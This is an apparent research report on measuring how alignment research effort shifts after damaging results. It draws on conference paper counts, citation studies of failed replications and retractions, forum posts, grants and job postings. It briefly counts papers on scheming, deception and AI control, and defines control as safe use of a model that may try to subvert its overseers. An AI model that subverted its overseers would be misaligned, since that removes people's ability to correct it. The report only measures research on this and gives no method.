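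Silva's rule for classifying robustness research probably explains much of this. Silva counts adversarial robustness as safety when it concerns language models or agents, but as reliability when it concerns narrow vision models. Interpretability counts as safety even on toy models, as long as it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason. In 2020, robustness research was mostly about image classifiers, so the rule excluded most of it. As language models spread, research on attacking them began to count as safety. Interpretability's share would then have fallen even if researchers had kept dividing their time between the two subjects in the same way.

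The totals for the full periods show other differences in labelling:

| Area | Three-conference study, 2019–2026 | Silva, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
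| Scheming and deception | 34 (1%) | 14 (1%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Adversarial robustness and red-teaming together make up 25% of safety papers in both studies, but the split between them is very different. The two models may have labeled similar papers about attacks differently. The comparison is rough, because 43% of the papers in the three-conference study are from 2026, which Silva doesn't cover. Different labeling also can't explain the early years, because robustness, red-teaming and several other areas together made up only 18% of Silva's safety papers in 2020.

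The choice of conferences may matter too. The language-processing conferences probably added papers on what early language models represent, which would count as interpretability.

Chance is a less likely explanation. The group had 19 of Silva's 34 safety papers in 2020. If those papers were a random sample, the 95% interval for the group's share would be about 39% to 71%, and the 2025 figure is below that range.

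The small base makes the result very sensitive to classification, though. Silva reports that the second step lowered the safety share by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points in every year. With 6,946 accepted papers in 2020, a 1.5-point drop means the second step removed roughly 100 safety candidates and kept 34. In 2025 it removed roughly 300 and kept 1,282. So the 2020 figures depend heavily on the step where the models agreed least.

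If Silva had kept all of these candidates and none of the extra ones was about interpretability, the group's share would have risen from about 14% to 26%. This is an extreme case, since some of the extra papers surely were about interpretability. But adding only about 25 papers on other subjects to 2020 would bring that year's share down to the 2025 level.

A claim that a topic has lost share should therefore hold under at least two definitions, and the comparison should start in a year with hundreds of safety papers rather than dozens. In both conference studies, 2024 is the first year that clearly has enough papers, which leaves only one year of baseline before the negative results on SAEs in early 2025.

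### Papers from companies

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, followed five AI companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They began with 9,439 papers on generative AI. A keyword filter removed roughly half, and a language model then narrowed the rest to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, a category that includes bias, privacy and policy. Companies increasingly concentrated their research on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to bias.

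A database can miss an important laboratory. OpenAlex, a large open database of research, contained no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues collected them from the company's website. They also noticed that their data seemed to lack one of OpenAI's most influential papers, which had about 13,000 citations. They had only an earlier version, with no citation count.

They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. This reduced the 1,178 papers to the equivalent of 693, because many co-authors worked elsewhere. Fractional counts probably measure research effort better than whole counts, since a laboratory with one author out of twenty usually did only a small part of the work.

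Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that published research on generative AI declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a report that the company might be publishing less for competitive reasons. If so, a fall in the company's papers on a method wouldn't be enough to conclude that its researchers had stopped working on it.

### Counts by method and by month

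No published study appears to count alignment papers by both method and month. The conference studies report annual totals, and their categories are too broad to show a move between methods. If half the SAE researchers switched to linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one property from a model's activations, their papers would still count as interpretability. Silva also recorded each paper's general approach, such as an attack, a training intervention or an analysis of a model's internals, but SAE and probe papers would both fall into the last category.

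Some of the narrower categories have too few papers to measure changes in research effort. Control research, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it tries to subvert its overseers, had nine papers in eight years in the three-conference study. At that rate, about a third of years would have no control papers just by chance. If everybody abandoned the subject, it would take about three years without a paper before chance became an unlikely explanation.

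Much safety research never reaches a conference, which is one reason *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) also collected wikis and interview transcripts. The low count therefore doesn't mean that few people work on control.

The three-conference study published its label for every paper, so a finer count could start from the 657 interpretability papers. Somebody could record the method each paper uses, what the paper does with that method, and the date of its first preprint. At five minutes per abstract, this would take about 55 hours.

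Such a count would still cover only accepted papers. After a damaging result, reviewers might become more sceptical of the method and reject more papers about it, so the count could fall even if researchers submitted as many as before. ICLR makes its rejected submissions public, so an analyst could count submissions there instead.

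## Citations after failed replications and retractions

Most of the good measurements of how scientists respond to damaging results use citation counts, which track how often later authors refer to a particular paper rather than how much researchers publish on a topic. These measurements come from psychology, economics and medicine, and nobody seems to have made similar ones for alignment research.

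### What a citation can mean

An author might cite a paper to build on its result, to give readers background, or to criticise it. If a damaging result makes researchers doubt a paper, fewer of them should build on it and more should criticise it, so total citations could rise or fall.

Background citations may hardly change. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that scientists choose references mainly to persuade readers, rather than for their relevance or validity. If so, someone who needs a reference for a familiar idea has little reason to drop a discredited paper that readers still accept.

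Coupé and Reed (2021), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, suggest several reasons why a paper might gain citations after a failed replication. The replication may introduce the paper to people who had never heard of it, or convince them that it was important enough to test. Authors who write about the value of replication may also cite the paper as an example of a finding that failed to replicate. The replication also cites the original, which noticeably raises the count when a paper gets only two or three citations a year.

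### Two estimates from psychology

*Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) followed 98 articles that selective psychology journals published in 2008. In 2015, a large project reported its attempts to replicate them. Articles that failed to replicate lost 5% to 9% of their citations relative to those that replicated, but the difference wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the originals also cited the replication attempt.

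Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 papers that had failed to replicate. They compared each paper's later citations with the number expected from its age, publication year and citation pattern before the failed replication. They estimate that citations fell by an average of 14%, from about 24 a year to 21, and the decline grew over time.

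How fast it grew depends on the statistical model. Their coefficients imply roughly these declines:

| Years after the failed replication | Main model | Model of raw citation counts | Model centred on each paper's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 12% | 3% |
| 3 | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| 5 | 46% | 32% | 19% |

Another version gives 57% after five years. The average of 14% is smaller than most of these figures, perhaps because it covers all 14 years after publication, including those before the failed replication. Every version shows a growing decline, but they differ on whether citations fall much in the first year, so it is hard to estimate an onset lag from this work. The half-time can't be estimated because the decline hadn't levelled off.

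Much of the difference from von Hippel's result could come from the comparison group. Von Hippel compared papers that failed to replicate with papers that replicated in the same project, so anything that affected both groups equally cancels out. Clark and colleagues had no such group. They note that criticism of psychology's past research norms may also have reduced citations to these papers, and that their design can't separate this from the effect of the failed replications. Suppose general distrust cut citations to all older psychology papers by 8%, and failing to replicate cut citations to the failed ones by a further 6.5%. Clark's design would show a 14% decline, while von Hippel's would show 6.5%.

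Some evidence suggests that citations decline after a replication whether or not it succeeds. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, studied 80 papers from three replication projects in psychology, economics and general science. In their model, after the replications appeared, yearly citations to the papers that failed to replicate were about nine below their earlier trend. Citations to the papers that replicated fell by nearly as much, and the difference between the two groups was not significant. A researcher who studied only the failed papers could have attributed the whole drop to the failures. Some of the drop may reflect citations levelling off as papers age, which the more flexible curve in Clark's model should handle better.

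Von Hippel's result is also compatible with a real effect. Only a little over a third of the experiments in the 2015 project replicated, so the sample probably contained about 60 failures. Clark and colleagues calculated that their design needed around 100 papers to have an 80% chance of detecting the initial drop. With fewer papers and a noisier comparison, von Hippel's analysis might easily have failed to detect a true decline of 14%.

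Visibility may also have mattered. The 2015 project reported on 100 experiments together, so an author who had heard of it might not have known that a particular paper had failed to replicate. Just over half of the failed replications that Clark and colleagues collected came from large projects, and they found the rest by searching for terms such as "direct replication" and "failed". A separate paper about one failed replication is probably easier to connect with the original.

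A decline that grows over time is easier to see with a longer follow-up. Papers in Clark's sample had about five years of data on average after the failed replication. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data ended at the end of 2019, which left only one year of follow-up for the general-science papers.

Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, examined 95 replications and found little evidence that citation patterns changed in response to the results. This agrees with von Hippel's finding, but both studies used replications from the 2015 project, so it adds little independent support. On balance, citations to psychology papers probably fall somewhat after a failed replication, although it's unclear how much of the fall the replication causes.

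### What later authors wrote about the failures

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also checked whether citations to papers that had failed to replicate mentioned the failure. They looked up 2,461 such citations and could classify 83% of them. Only 12% acknowledged the failure, even counting those that described the evidence as mixed. For the psychology papers, the share was 10% in 2016, 8% in 2017, 21% in 2018 and 7% in 2019, so acknowledgement did not rise steadily.

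These replications varied in strength, so some authors may have had good reasons to ignore them. In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) chose four cases where ignoring the replication is harder to justify. The replications had 23 to 211 times as many participants as the originals, and none found an effect. The researchers read 604 articles that cited the originals and recorded whether each treated the finding favourably.

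One case was ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. In 2016, a replication with over 2,000 participants found no effect. The best-known paper on the idea, from 1998, was cited 191 times in 2015 and 199 times in 2019. Favourable citations made up 79% of the total before the replication and 77% afterwards. Only about a fifth of the later articles also cited the replication, and that share didn't rise between 2017 and 2019.

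The response was stronger for facial feedback, the idea that people find cartoons funnier when a pen held in the mouth makes them smile. Citations to the original study fell from 56 in 2015 to 41 in 2019, and the favourable share fell from 88% to 78%. Multiplying these figures suggests that favourable citations fell by about 35%, while total citations fell by 27%. The share of articles that also cited the replication rose from 13% to 41%.

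The two replications appeared within three months of each other, in the same discipline and with similar sample sizes, but citations to one paper barely changed while those to the other fell by a quarter. So a single case in psychology or alignment can't establish how fast a field usually responds.

Some authors knew about the failed replications and disagreed with them. Of 60 articles that cited a replication and still treated the original favourably, 31 gave a reason. Across all the articles that cited both, Hardwicke and colleagues counted 58 arguments for the originals, 45 of which concerned differences in method or special conditions that the effect needed. Original authors helped write only three of the 45 articles that contained these arguments, so most of the defences came from other researchers.

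Pesquisa FAPESP's *The slow path to self-correction in science* describes a 2007 study of claims that vitamin E protects the heart, beta-carotene prevents cancer and estrogen protects against Alzheimer's disease. Randomised trials refuted all three, but citations to the original studies fell very slowly, and many researchers kept citing them favourably.

A study can keep being cited after researchers have stopped believing it. *Concerns About Replicability Across Two Crises in Social Psychology* describes researchers' frustration that certain studies remained highly cited although the community knew informally that nobody could replicate them. Those researchers had presumably stopped building on the studies years before any failed replication appeared in a journal, so anyone using citations to date their response would have placed it far too late.

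### Economics and a larger database

Coupé and Reed studied 204 replicated papers in economics, 111 of which had negative replications. They searched a pool of 112,000 papers for controls from the same year and field with nearly the same citation history. They found no sign that a negative replication reduced citations after three or five years.

Their method works best for papers with few citations, because it's hard to find a close match for a paper with hundreds. The main samples contained only 74 to 142 of the 204 papers. In the analysis they consider most reliable, the typical paper in the two closest-matched samples had about five to eight citations in total when its replication appeared. For such a paper, a 14% decline would be less than one citation a year. The estimates for individual years ranged from a loss of 0.4 citations to a gain of 1.7, so the analysis could easily have missed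 a decline of this size.

Wallrich and Röseler are running a larger study using a database of more than 1,000 replications from different fields. They compare papers that failed to replicate with matched controls and test whether the effect depends on a paper's open-access status or its journal's rank. The team presented preliminary results in May 2026 but doesn't seem to have published final estimates yet.

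FORRT's dashboard, which updates weekly, also counts articles that cite both the original and a replication, which shows whether later authors had come across the new evidence. A protocol for a randomised trial proposes notifying some preprint authors about replication studies. If notified authors changed their papers, that would suggest that many people keep citing failed findings because they haven't heard of the failure. If they didn't, disagreement or indifference would be a better explanation.

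### Retractions

Scientists respond much more strongly when a journal retracts a paper than when a replication fails. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* describes a study by Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012) that compared retracted biomedical papers with the papers immediately before and after them in the same journal. Within a year of retraction, the retracted papers received 45% as many citations as their neighbours, and this later fell to 20%. If both groups were cited equally before the retractions, the eventual fall was 80% and more than half of it happened in the first year, which puts the half-time at less than a year.

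Publication delays therefore can't fully explain the weak response to failed replications. Authors can remove a reference quickly, even from a nearly finished paper. Changing a research project takes longer, so a sharp fall in citations might come well before a fall in new papers on the topic.

Retracted papers still get some citations. Furman and colleagues examined later citations to 20 retracted papers and found that most of the citing authors either seemed to know about the retraction or weren't relying on the findings. Some cited the retracted paper only to argue that its topic was interesting.

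Retraction is a clearer signal than a failed replication because the journal announces that something is wrong, whereas researchers often dispute whether a replication has failed. Clancy also notes that most retractions happen within two years of publication. Failed replications usually come later, when other researchers may already have built a research programme on the finding. Retractions also stand out because they are rare, at about 1.4 per 10,000 papers in biology and medicine.

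For research effort, a retraction's effect on the surrounding topic matters more than its effect on the retracted paper. Azoulay, Furman, Krieger and Murray (2015) looked at papers that shared keywords but no authors with a retracted paper. Coupé and Reed report that these related papers lost 5% to 10% of their yearly citations compared with controls, while the retracted papers lost 69%. Related papers lost the most citations when the retraction cast doubt on the findings rather than, for example, on permission to use the data.

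A fall in citations after a failed replication or retraction may mean that researchers are leaving the topic, or that they have stayed and become more careful about which papers they trust. Counting new papers and grants in the surrounding topic would distinguish these possibilities better than counting citations.

A retraction can also reduce citations to the authors' other work. In a study by Lu and colleagues (2013) that Clancy describes, these citations fell by about 10% after a few years when somebody else had reported the problem, but there was no detectable effect when the authors reported it themselves. A later study by the same team found that well-known authors largely avoided this loss, while their less prominent co-authors did not.

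The closest parallel to an alignment method losing support may be social priming, the psychological study of how subtle cues affect behaviour. Much of this research failed to replicate. Clancy mentions a news report with anecdotal evidence that research using social priming then declined rapidly, but found no peer-reviewed study of the change. Even a measured decline would be hard to attribute to the failed replications. *Psychology, replication & beyond* argues that psychologists abandon hypotheses largely because they lose interest, and rarely because of one decisive negative result.

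### How far this applies to alignment

Damaging results in alignment are usually closer to failed replications than to retractions. No journal or other authority rules that a method has failed, so its supporters can keep disputing the result. After such a result, citations to alignment papers probably generally fall more slowly than citations to retracted papers do.

Citations in alignment research might fall faster than in psychology, because developers sometimes publish damaging results about their own methods, as Smith and colleagues did for SAEs. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (Eriksson and Simpson, 2013) reports three experiments on belief in findings that later work had invalidated. Belief fell sharply when the original authors accepted that the new evidence undermined their conclusions, and when the failed replication appeared in the same journal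 as the original. This suggests that a concession from a method's developers is unusually persuasive. But the experiments measured belief rather than research choices, so they're only indirect evidence about effort.

Alignment research may have too few replications for the psychology studies to be repeated there. In Navaie's July 2026 pilot, none of ten papers cited an independent replication, third-party audit or external red-team study of its central claim. Four of the papers covered training models with human feedback, three covered red-teaming and safety evaluation, two covered interpretability and one covered robustness. The 95% interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs from zero to 28%, so these checks could be almost absent or merely uncommon. Navaie plans to sample at least 30 papers with two coders.

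Searching the papers that cite each original would also find replications that appeared after it. Even then, alignment probably doesn't have the about 100 failed replications that Clark's design would need.

A psychology replication usually tests one finding from one paper, so it's clear which paper's citations to follow. A damaging result in alignment often concerns a method that dozens of papers have developed. Researchers might stop citing the early papers and cite papers on newer versions instead, even if the method stays as popular as ever. An analyst would need to follow citations to the whole group of papers and count each citing paper only once.

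Growth in the literature can hide a decline in citations, just as it can hide a decline in paper counts. Suppose a paper gets 100 citations in a year and the literature that might cite it grows by 44% in the next, the rate at which ICLR expanded. If nothing else changed, the paper would get 144 citations. A 14% loss would reduce this to 124, still 24% more than the year before. Comparison with control papers of a similar age and citation history would help correct for this.

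The psychology and economics studies counted citations by year, and Hardwicke and colleagues left out the year of each replication when they classified citations, because many of that year's articles were already on their way to publication. Alignment researchers often post a preprint soon after finishing a paper, so an analyst could count citations by month and see a response sooner. This requires a citation index that covers preprints well and records when each one first appeared. If the index used the date of the conference version instead, the response would seem to come months later than it did.

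As with paper counts, someone would need to read the citing papers to see what each one does with the method. Hardwicke and colleagues had a second person check every classification, which changed only 5% of them. Alignment papers might be harder to classify, since the same paper can both use a method and criticise it.

Citation indexes also miss many forum and blog posts, where much of the criticism of alignment methods appears. An analyst who checks whether later papers cite the criticism would therefore underestimate how many authors know about it. A researcher who read a critical post, dropped a project and never cited the post or the original method would look the same in the citation record as one who had lost interest.

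## Forum posts as an early signal

Much of what alignment researchers write never enters a citation index because they post it on forums. LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and the Alignment Forum is a more selective site for alignment research. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and takes a strong interest in AI safety. Researchers post negative results, plans and unfinished work on these sites, often before or instead of writing a paper. For instance, Smith and colleagues announced in a post that they were moving away from SAEs.

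A damaging result should also affect posts sooner than papers, because posts take less time to produce. If a post takes a month of work on average and a paper takes six, the same change of plans would show up in posts about five months earlier. Comments can also show who had heard of the result, since a researcher who argues under a critical post has evidently come across it, even if none of their papers cites it.

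### Building a monthly series

LessWrong and the EA Forum both let outsiders query their databases. The *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* explains how to request each post's date, author, score, number of votes and number of comments. Some requests are difficult or impossible, such as finding all of one user's replies to another, so it is easier to download everything and filter it afterwards. The download has to be split into batches, and a newer LessWrong interface for AI agents returns at most 100 items per list.

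Every Alignment Forum post is also a LessWrong post, so adding the two sites' totals counts Alignment Forum posts twice. The recorded dates also need checking, since one EA Forum post is dated 1972.

Tags are the obvious way to find posts on a topic, but people often add them long after a post appears. LessWrong introduced tags when it already had a ten-year archive, and in July 2020 the *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread* asked volunteers to tag the old posts. In early 2023 the site began using a language model to apply its broadest tags, such as "AI" and "Rationality". The announcement, *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)*, says that most other tags were still unreliable for old posts, and that the site had no good way to distinguish posts someone had checked and left untagged from posts no one had checked. A tag for a single alignment method would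 have both problems.

Suppose a method gets a steady 20 posts a month, and somebody creates a tag for it just after a damaging result. Volunteers tag 60% of the older posts and 90% of the new ones, so the tagged count rises from 12 to 18 a month, and the result appears to have increased interest. If volunteers later finish tagging the old posts, the same query will show no rise. Tagging drives can change the record quickly. In a comment on *The EA Forum Editing Festival has begun*, an organiser reported that a list of popular untagged posts had already shrunk by at least 80%.

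The share of posts with a given tag can drift even when every post is tagged. The average EA Forum post had 1.6 topic tags in September 2014 and 3.9 in June 2023. If the extra tags were spread evenly, the share of posts carrying any given tag would have more than doubled without any change in what people wrote about.

Applying one text classifier to every post, old and new, is safer than relying on the tags. The classifier will make mistakes, but it will apply the same rule in every month. Keeping a dated copy of the download also protects the series against later edits and deletions.

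Analysts often drop posts with low scores to remove noise, which creates another false trend. On LessWrong, an upvote used to add one point to a post's score, or karma. By 2020 a regular upvote from most longtime users added two, and strong upvotes raised the average to three or four. In the comments on the 2020 tagging call, a member of the site's team estimated that 25 points on an old post were equivalent to roughly 50 on a recent one. A fixed cut-off of 25 would therefore include more recent posts and exaggerate growth. Counting votes instead of points avoids this problem, though vote counts are still affected by changes in the number of readers.

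In *Raemon's Shortform*, Raemon describes a steep rise in the posts that LessWrong's moderators reject, from an average below one to about eight, and thinks most of the rejected posts are machine-written. If moderators miss some machine-written posts, recent counts of posts about a method can grow without more people working on it.

### A false decline in arXiv papers

The most detailed study of alignment forums is *Understanding AI alignment research*, in which Jan Kirchner and four colleagues collected about 6,000 items. These included 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, 707 papers from arXiv (the main preprint server for AI research) and 1,326 articles from blogs and personal websites. The rest were wiki entries, transcripts, newsletter summaries, reports and books. They also gathered more than 28,000 LessWrong posts for comparison.

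Most of the analysis covers the Alignment Forum and arXiv. Output grew from fewer than 20 articles in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. Some of the early growth probably came from the launch of the Alignment Forum in 2018, which gave researchers a new place to post.

To find subfields, Kirchner and colleagues used a language model to turn each article's title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Few forum posts have abstracts, so the researchers used the opening paragraphs instead. An algorithm then sorted the articles into five clusters, and the researchers chose a name for each by looking at its most prolific authors and most common words.

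| Cluster | Subject | Articles | Share by the five most prolific authors | Usual venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | 988 | 45% | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | Learning and respecting human preferences | 670 | 25% | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 13% | arXiv |
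| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | 29% | arXiv |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 | 18% | Alignment Forum |

The shares are sums of the paper's author counts, and they are upper limits because a co-authored article counts once for each author. Even so, a handful of people clearly wrote a large part of the work on foundations. Stuart Armstrong alone is an author of 154 of the 988 articles. If he had taken a year off, the cluster's output could have dropped noticeably without anyone losing confidence in the research.

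The clusters also can't show researchers moving from one method to another. According to the paper, articles with similar meanings don't necessarily use similar methods, and the choice of five clusters was partly subjective.

The number of alignment papers in the arXiv series dropped sharply after 2019, while posts on the Alignment Forum kept rising. If a damaging result had appeared in early 2020, these trends would have looked like a fast and very large response to it, with researchers abandoning formal papers for blog posts.

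Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their list of arXiv papers was missing newer ones, because it began as a bibliography from 2020 that they had extended by hand. To test this, they trained a classifier to distinguish the alignment papers on their list from other papers that those papers cited. They then ran it on every paper in arXiv's main AI category and added the 4,621 that scored above a threshold, more than six times as many as they had started with. With these papers included, the number of arXiv papers no longer declined but rose about as fast as the number of forum posts.

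The original fall was almost certainly a result of how the researchers had collected the data, but the corrected growth rate is less certain. In tests, the classifier had an AUC of 0.75, meaning it gave a random alignment paper a higher score than a random cited paper about 75% of the time. It probably let in many irrelevant papers, and the number of these false positives would have grown as the number of AI papers on arXiv grew.

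Anyone who sees a sudden fall in papers or posts after a damaging result should therefore first check how they got into the dataset. A fall is suspicious if it starts where a hand-made list ends or if it appears in unrelated topics at the same time.

### Surges and slumps with several causes

Even when the data are sound, a change in posting can have several causes at once. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), a post by a member of the LessWrong team, describes a surge in AI posts that began in April 2022. No core tag had accounted for more than 30% of posts in 2021, but AI posts came to dominate the site, while the number of posts on most other subjects stayed about the same.

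The post attributes the surge to several events. In April, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a very pessimistic post about the chances of solving alignment, and followed it a little later with a long list of reasons to expect disaster. Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 came out around the same time as the first post. Training programmes such as SERI MATS and Refine were also starting to bring new people into full-time safety work.

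This is one insider's impression, and the post doesn't measure how much each cause contributed. The cause matters for measuring effort because new full-time researchers add labour, whereas people alarmed by an essay may write one post and return to their jobs, yet both raise the monthly count. The surge also lowered the share of posts about rationality, even though people wrote as many of them as before.

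The EA Forum had a different kind of shock in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. Votes and comments peaked that month. Comments then fell rapidly in early 2023, and posts also declined over the year. AI safety became the most frequent topic from March, probably because of GPT-4's release and an open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful models.

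The fall in comments is easy to misread because it started from a peak that the scandal had caused. The forum's team had also moved discussions about the community off the front page, which would have reduced comments whatever people thought of the movement. A damaging result about an alignment method could produce the same pattern on a smaller scale. If a method usually attracts 100 comments a month, gets 300 in the month of the result and then returns to 100, comments have fallen by two-thirds from the peak but are no lower than before the result.

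There is much less evidence for later years. Brooks and two collaborators downloaded EA Forum posts and comments from 2024 and 2025, grouped the posts into as many as 60 clusters and built a tool for tracking keywords. Brooks found few notable trends apart from a rise in discussion of soil animals. In July 2025, "nematode" was a more popular keyword than "existential risk", though effective altruists presumably weren't putting more work into nematodes than into preventing human extinction. A few enthusiasts can also strongly affect keyword counts, since one user had written 1,134 comments.

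No published analysis seems to track forum posts about individual alignment methods through 2025 and 2026. The data are public, so such an analysis would mainly require time to classify the posts.

### Separating researchers from commentators

You can't tell from votes which posts matter for measuring effort. In the December 2025 archive of LessWrong (2025), Steven Byrnes's proposal for a field of reward function design has 118 points and a proposal by the user jsteinhardt for scaling up interpretability has 117, while a post titled "Can Claude teach me to make coffee?" has 120. The coffee post also has 19 comments, compared with two for the interpretability proposal.

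An analyst could instead list everyone who had published experiments on the method before the damaging result, and follow only their posts. The list has to be fixed in advance, or critics who run one experiment after the result would count as researchers on the method. Someone would then read each post and record whether it reports new experiments, announces plans or discusses other people's work. Citations don't help much with this. One commenter on the LessWrong team's 2022 post complained that, unlike academic papers, most posts on the site don't cite earlier work or explain how they relate to it.

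Tracking individual researchers works badly because most of those in Kirchner's data had published fewer than five articles in total. A researcher who posts about three times a year at random intervals has a 22% chance of posting nothing in any given six months, so half a year of silence is only weak evidence that the person has moved on. Thirty such researchers would together write about 45 posts in six months, with a standard deviation of about seven. If they wrote only 25, the drop would probably not be due to chance.

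People who post less about a method after a damaging result might have become busier or started posting elsewhere. Counting their posts on other subjects helps to rule this out. If they write 20 fewer posts about the method and 20 more about something else, they have probably changed topic.

### What a post can date

Forum posts are very good for dating public events. A forum records the day a team published a negative result, and often the day other researchers first replied, so researchers can measure how long a particular person took to respond in public. As with papers, though, the team may have known the result well before posting it.

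Posts can also show when a researcher changed their mind, if they say so. These statements are more informative than a monthly count because they give reasons, which can distinguish people who dropped a method because of the damaging result from people who found something more interesting. But researchers who explain themselves in public may not be typical, because those who quietly drop a method have little reason to write about it and those who still believe in it may feel no need to reply.

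Forum data will miss organisations that post little. *EA Forum's interest in cause areas over time*, an earlier analysis of tags, found far more posts on subjects such as community building than on any specific cause. It also suggested that many research reports appear only on the websites of the organisations that produced them. A laboratory that publishes its alignment research only on its own site could reassign a whole team without any change in the forum data.

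Forum posts can't show how many research hours have moved. A researcher may announce a change of direction and then spend four months finishing the old project. If a team of eight writes that it is giving a method lower priority, two people may have switched to other work, or seven may have.

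## Grants, job postings and team changes

Grants, job postings and staff lists record money and people, so they reflect research effort more directly than papers, citations or posts do. But they are much rarer. A method with 40 papers a month might get one grant or none in that time, far too few for the statistical tools described earlier. These records are more useful for dating particular decisions, if the analyst knows what each date refers to.

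### Four dates for one grant

A researcher applies for a grant, the funder decides, the money arrives, and somebody adds the grant to a database. In this invented example, a damaging result appears between the first two steps:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 January | The researcher applies for money to work on a method |
| 10 March | Another team publishes a damaging result about the method |
| 20 April | The funder approves the grant |
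| 1 June | The funder pays, and the work begins |
| 5 September | The grant appears in a public database |

The researcher chose the method almost two months before the bad news, but somebody who saw only the last three dates would think the researcher chose it despite the news. The application date is the best guide to what the applicant believed, and the decision date is the best guide to what the funder believed. The payment date is usually closest to the start of the work, although some researchers begin earlier on savings or other grants. The database date shows only when outsiders could have found out about the grant.

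Funders usually publish their awards but not the applications they reject, which makes a fall in awards hard to interpret. Say a funder used to approve ten of 20 applications a year for work on a method, and now approves five. If applications have dropped to ten, researchers are leaving the method, but if the funder still gets 20, they want to continue and can't get the money.

A study of response times would ideally use the grant applications themselves, with exact dates. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, had unusually good access to applications at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. To compare scientists who were competing for the same money, he grouped applications by fiscal year of submission and other factors. This suits his purpose, but two applications in the same fiscal year can be eleven months apart, so the grouping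 is too coarse to measure a lag of a few months.

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Long-Term Future Fund both pay for alignment research and publish lists of grants. Before using either list, an analyst should find out which of the four dates it gives and how long new grants take to appear. The latest months may be incomplete, as they are in databases of papers.

A call for proposals is often easier to date than a grant. It has a publication date, usually lists the topics the funder wants, and comes out before anyone has applied.

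### Long grants and grants without a topic

New awards can stop long before the money runs out. If a funder awards g grants a month and each lasts D months, the number of active grants settles at g·D. If the funder then stops making awards, the number still active after t months is

g·(D − t)

A funder that awards one three-year grant a month has 36 active grants when it stops making awards and 18 a year and a half later. The half-time for active grants is therefore 18 months, even though new awards fell to zero immediately. Researchers might move faster if the funder lets them change their plans partway through a grant.

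Recording a grant's full amount in the month it is awarded also distorts the timing of effort. A three-year grant of $3.6 million looks like a one-month surge, but the team probably spends about $100,000 a month. To estimate effort, the analyst should spread the money over the grant period.

General-support grants have no topic, because the organisation decides how to spend them. For example, a funder might give $2 million a year to projects on one method and $10 million a year to organisations that spend a fifth of it on the same method. The funder then pays for $4 million of work on the method each year, but the grant descriptions show only half of it. If the funder ends the project grants, recorded support falls by 100% but actual support falls by only 50%. If the organisations drop the method instead, actual support also falls by 50%, but recorded support doesn't change.

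Papers that name their funders can show some of what general support paid for, but only after the work comes out.

### Job postings

Many organisations list open jobs on a career page, and the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, keeps dated copies of many such pages. If a copy from 3 March has no job for SAE research and a copy from 20 May has one, the organisation posted it between those dates. A job that opened and closed between the two copies would appear in neither. Job boards often show an exact posting date, but an employer may reset it by reposting an old advertisement.

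The number of open jobs is a poor measure of hiring because it also depends on how long each job stays open. A laboratory that posts four jobs a month and fills each in two months will have about eight open at any time. If filling each job starts to take three months, the laboratory will have about twelve open, 50% more, even though it still hires about four people a month. Counting newly posted jobs avoids this problem.

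Some employers also keep an advertisement open all year, through which they might hire five people or nobody. A job title such as "research scientist, alignment" could cover almost any method. The full description is more informative, but employers often copy it from earlier advertisements, so a method can stay in the text after the team has lost interest in it.

A job posting appears before the work starts, because the employer still has to interview candidates and make an offer, and the new person may have to leave another job first. If the posting disappears, the employer may have hired somebody, cancelled the job or frozen its budget. Staff pages can help distinguish these cases a few months later.

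Job postings are better evidence that an organisation is expanding work on a method than that it is abandoning the method. A laboratory can move existing staff to other projects without advertising, so the only sign in its postings would be a lack of new jobs involving the method. That is weak evidence if the laboratory rarely advertised such jobs before.

### Projects in training programmes

Training programmes may be a better source of dated decisions about which topics to work on. MATS, one of the best-known, pairs new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, governance and security. Each cohort works for 12 weeks in Berkeley, and some members continue in London for another 6 to 12 months. Everyone in a cohort starts at about the same time, so the projects on offer show what mentors considered worth a newcomer's time at that point.

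The project list should change well before the papers do. A member who stays for the full extension spends about 15 months in the programme, so papers from one cohort can come out more than a year apart. An analyst who waited for the papers would mix fast projects from one cohort with slow projects from the previous one.

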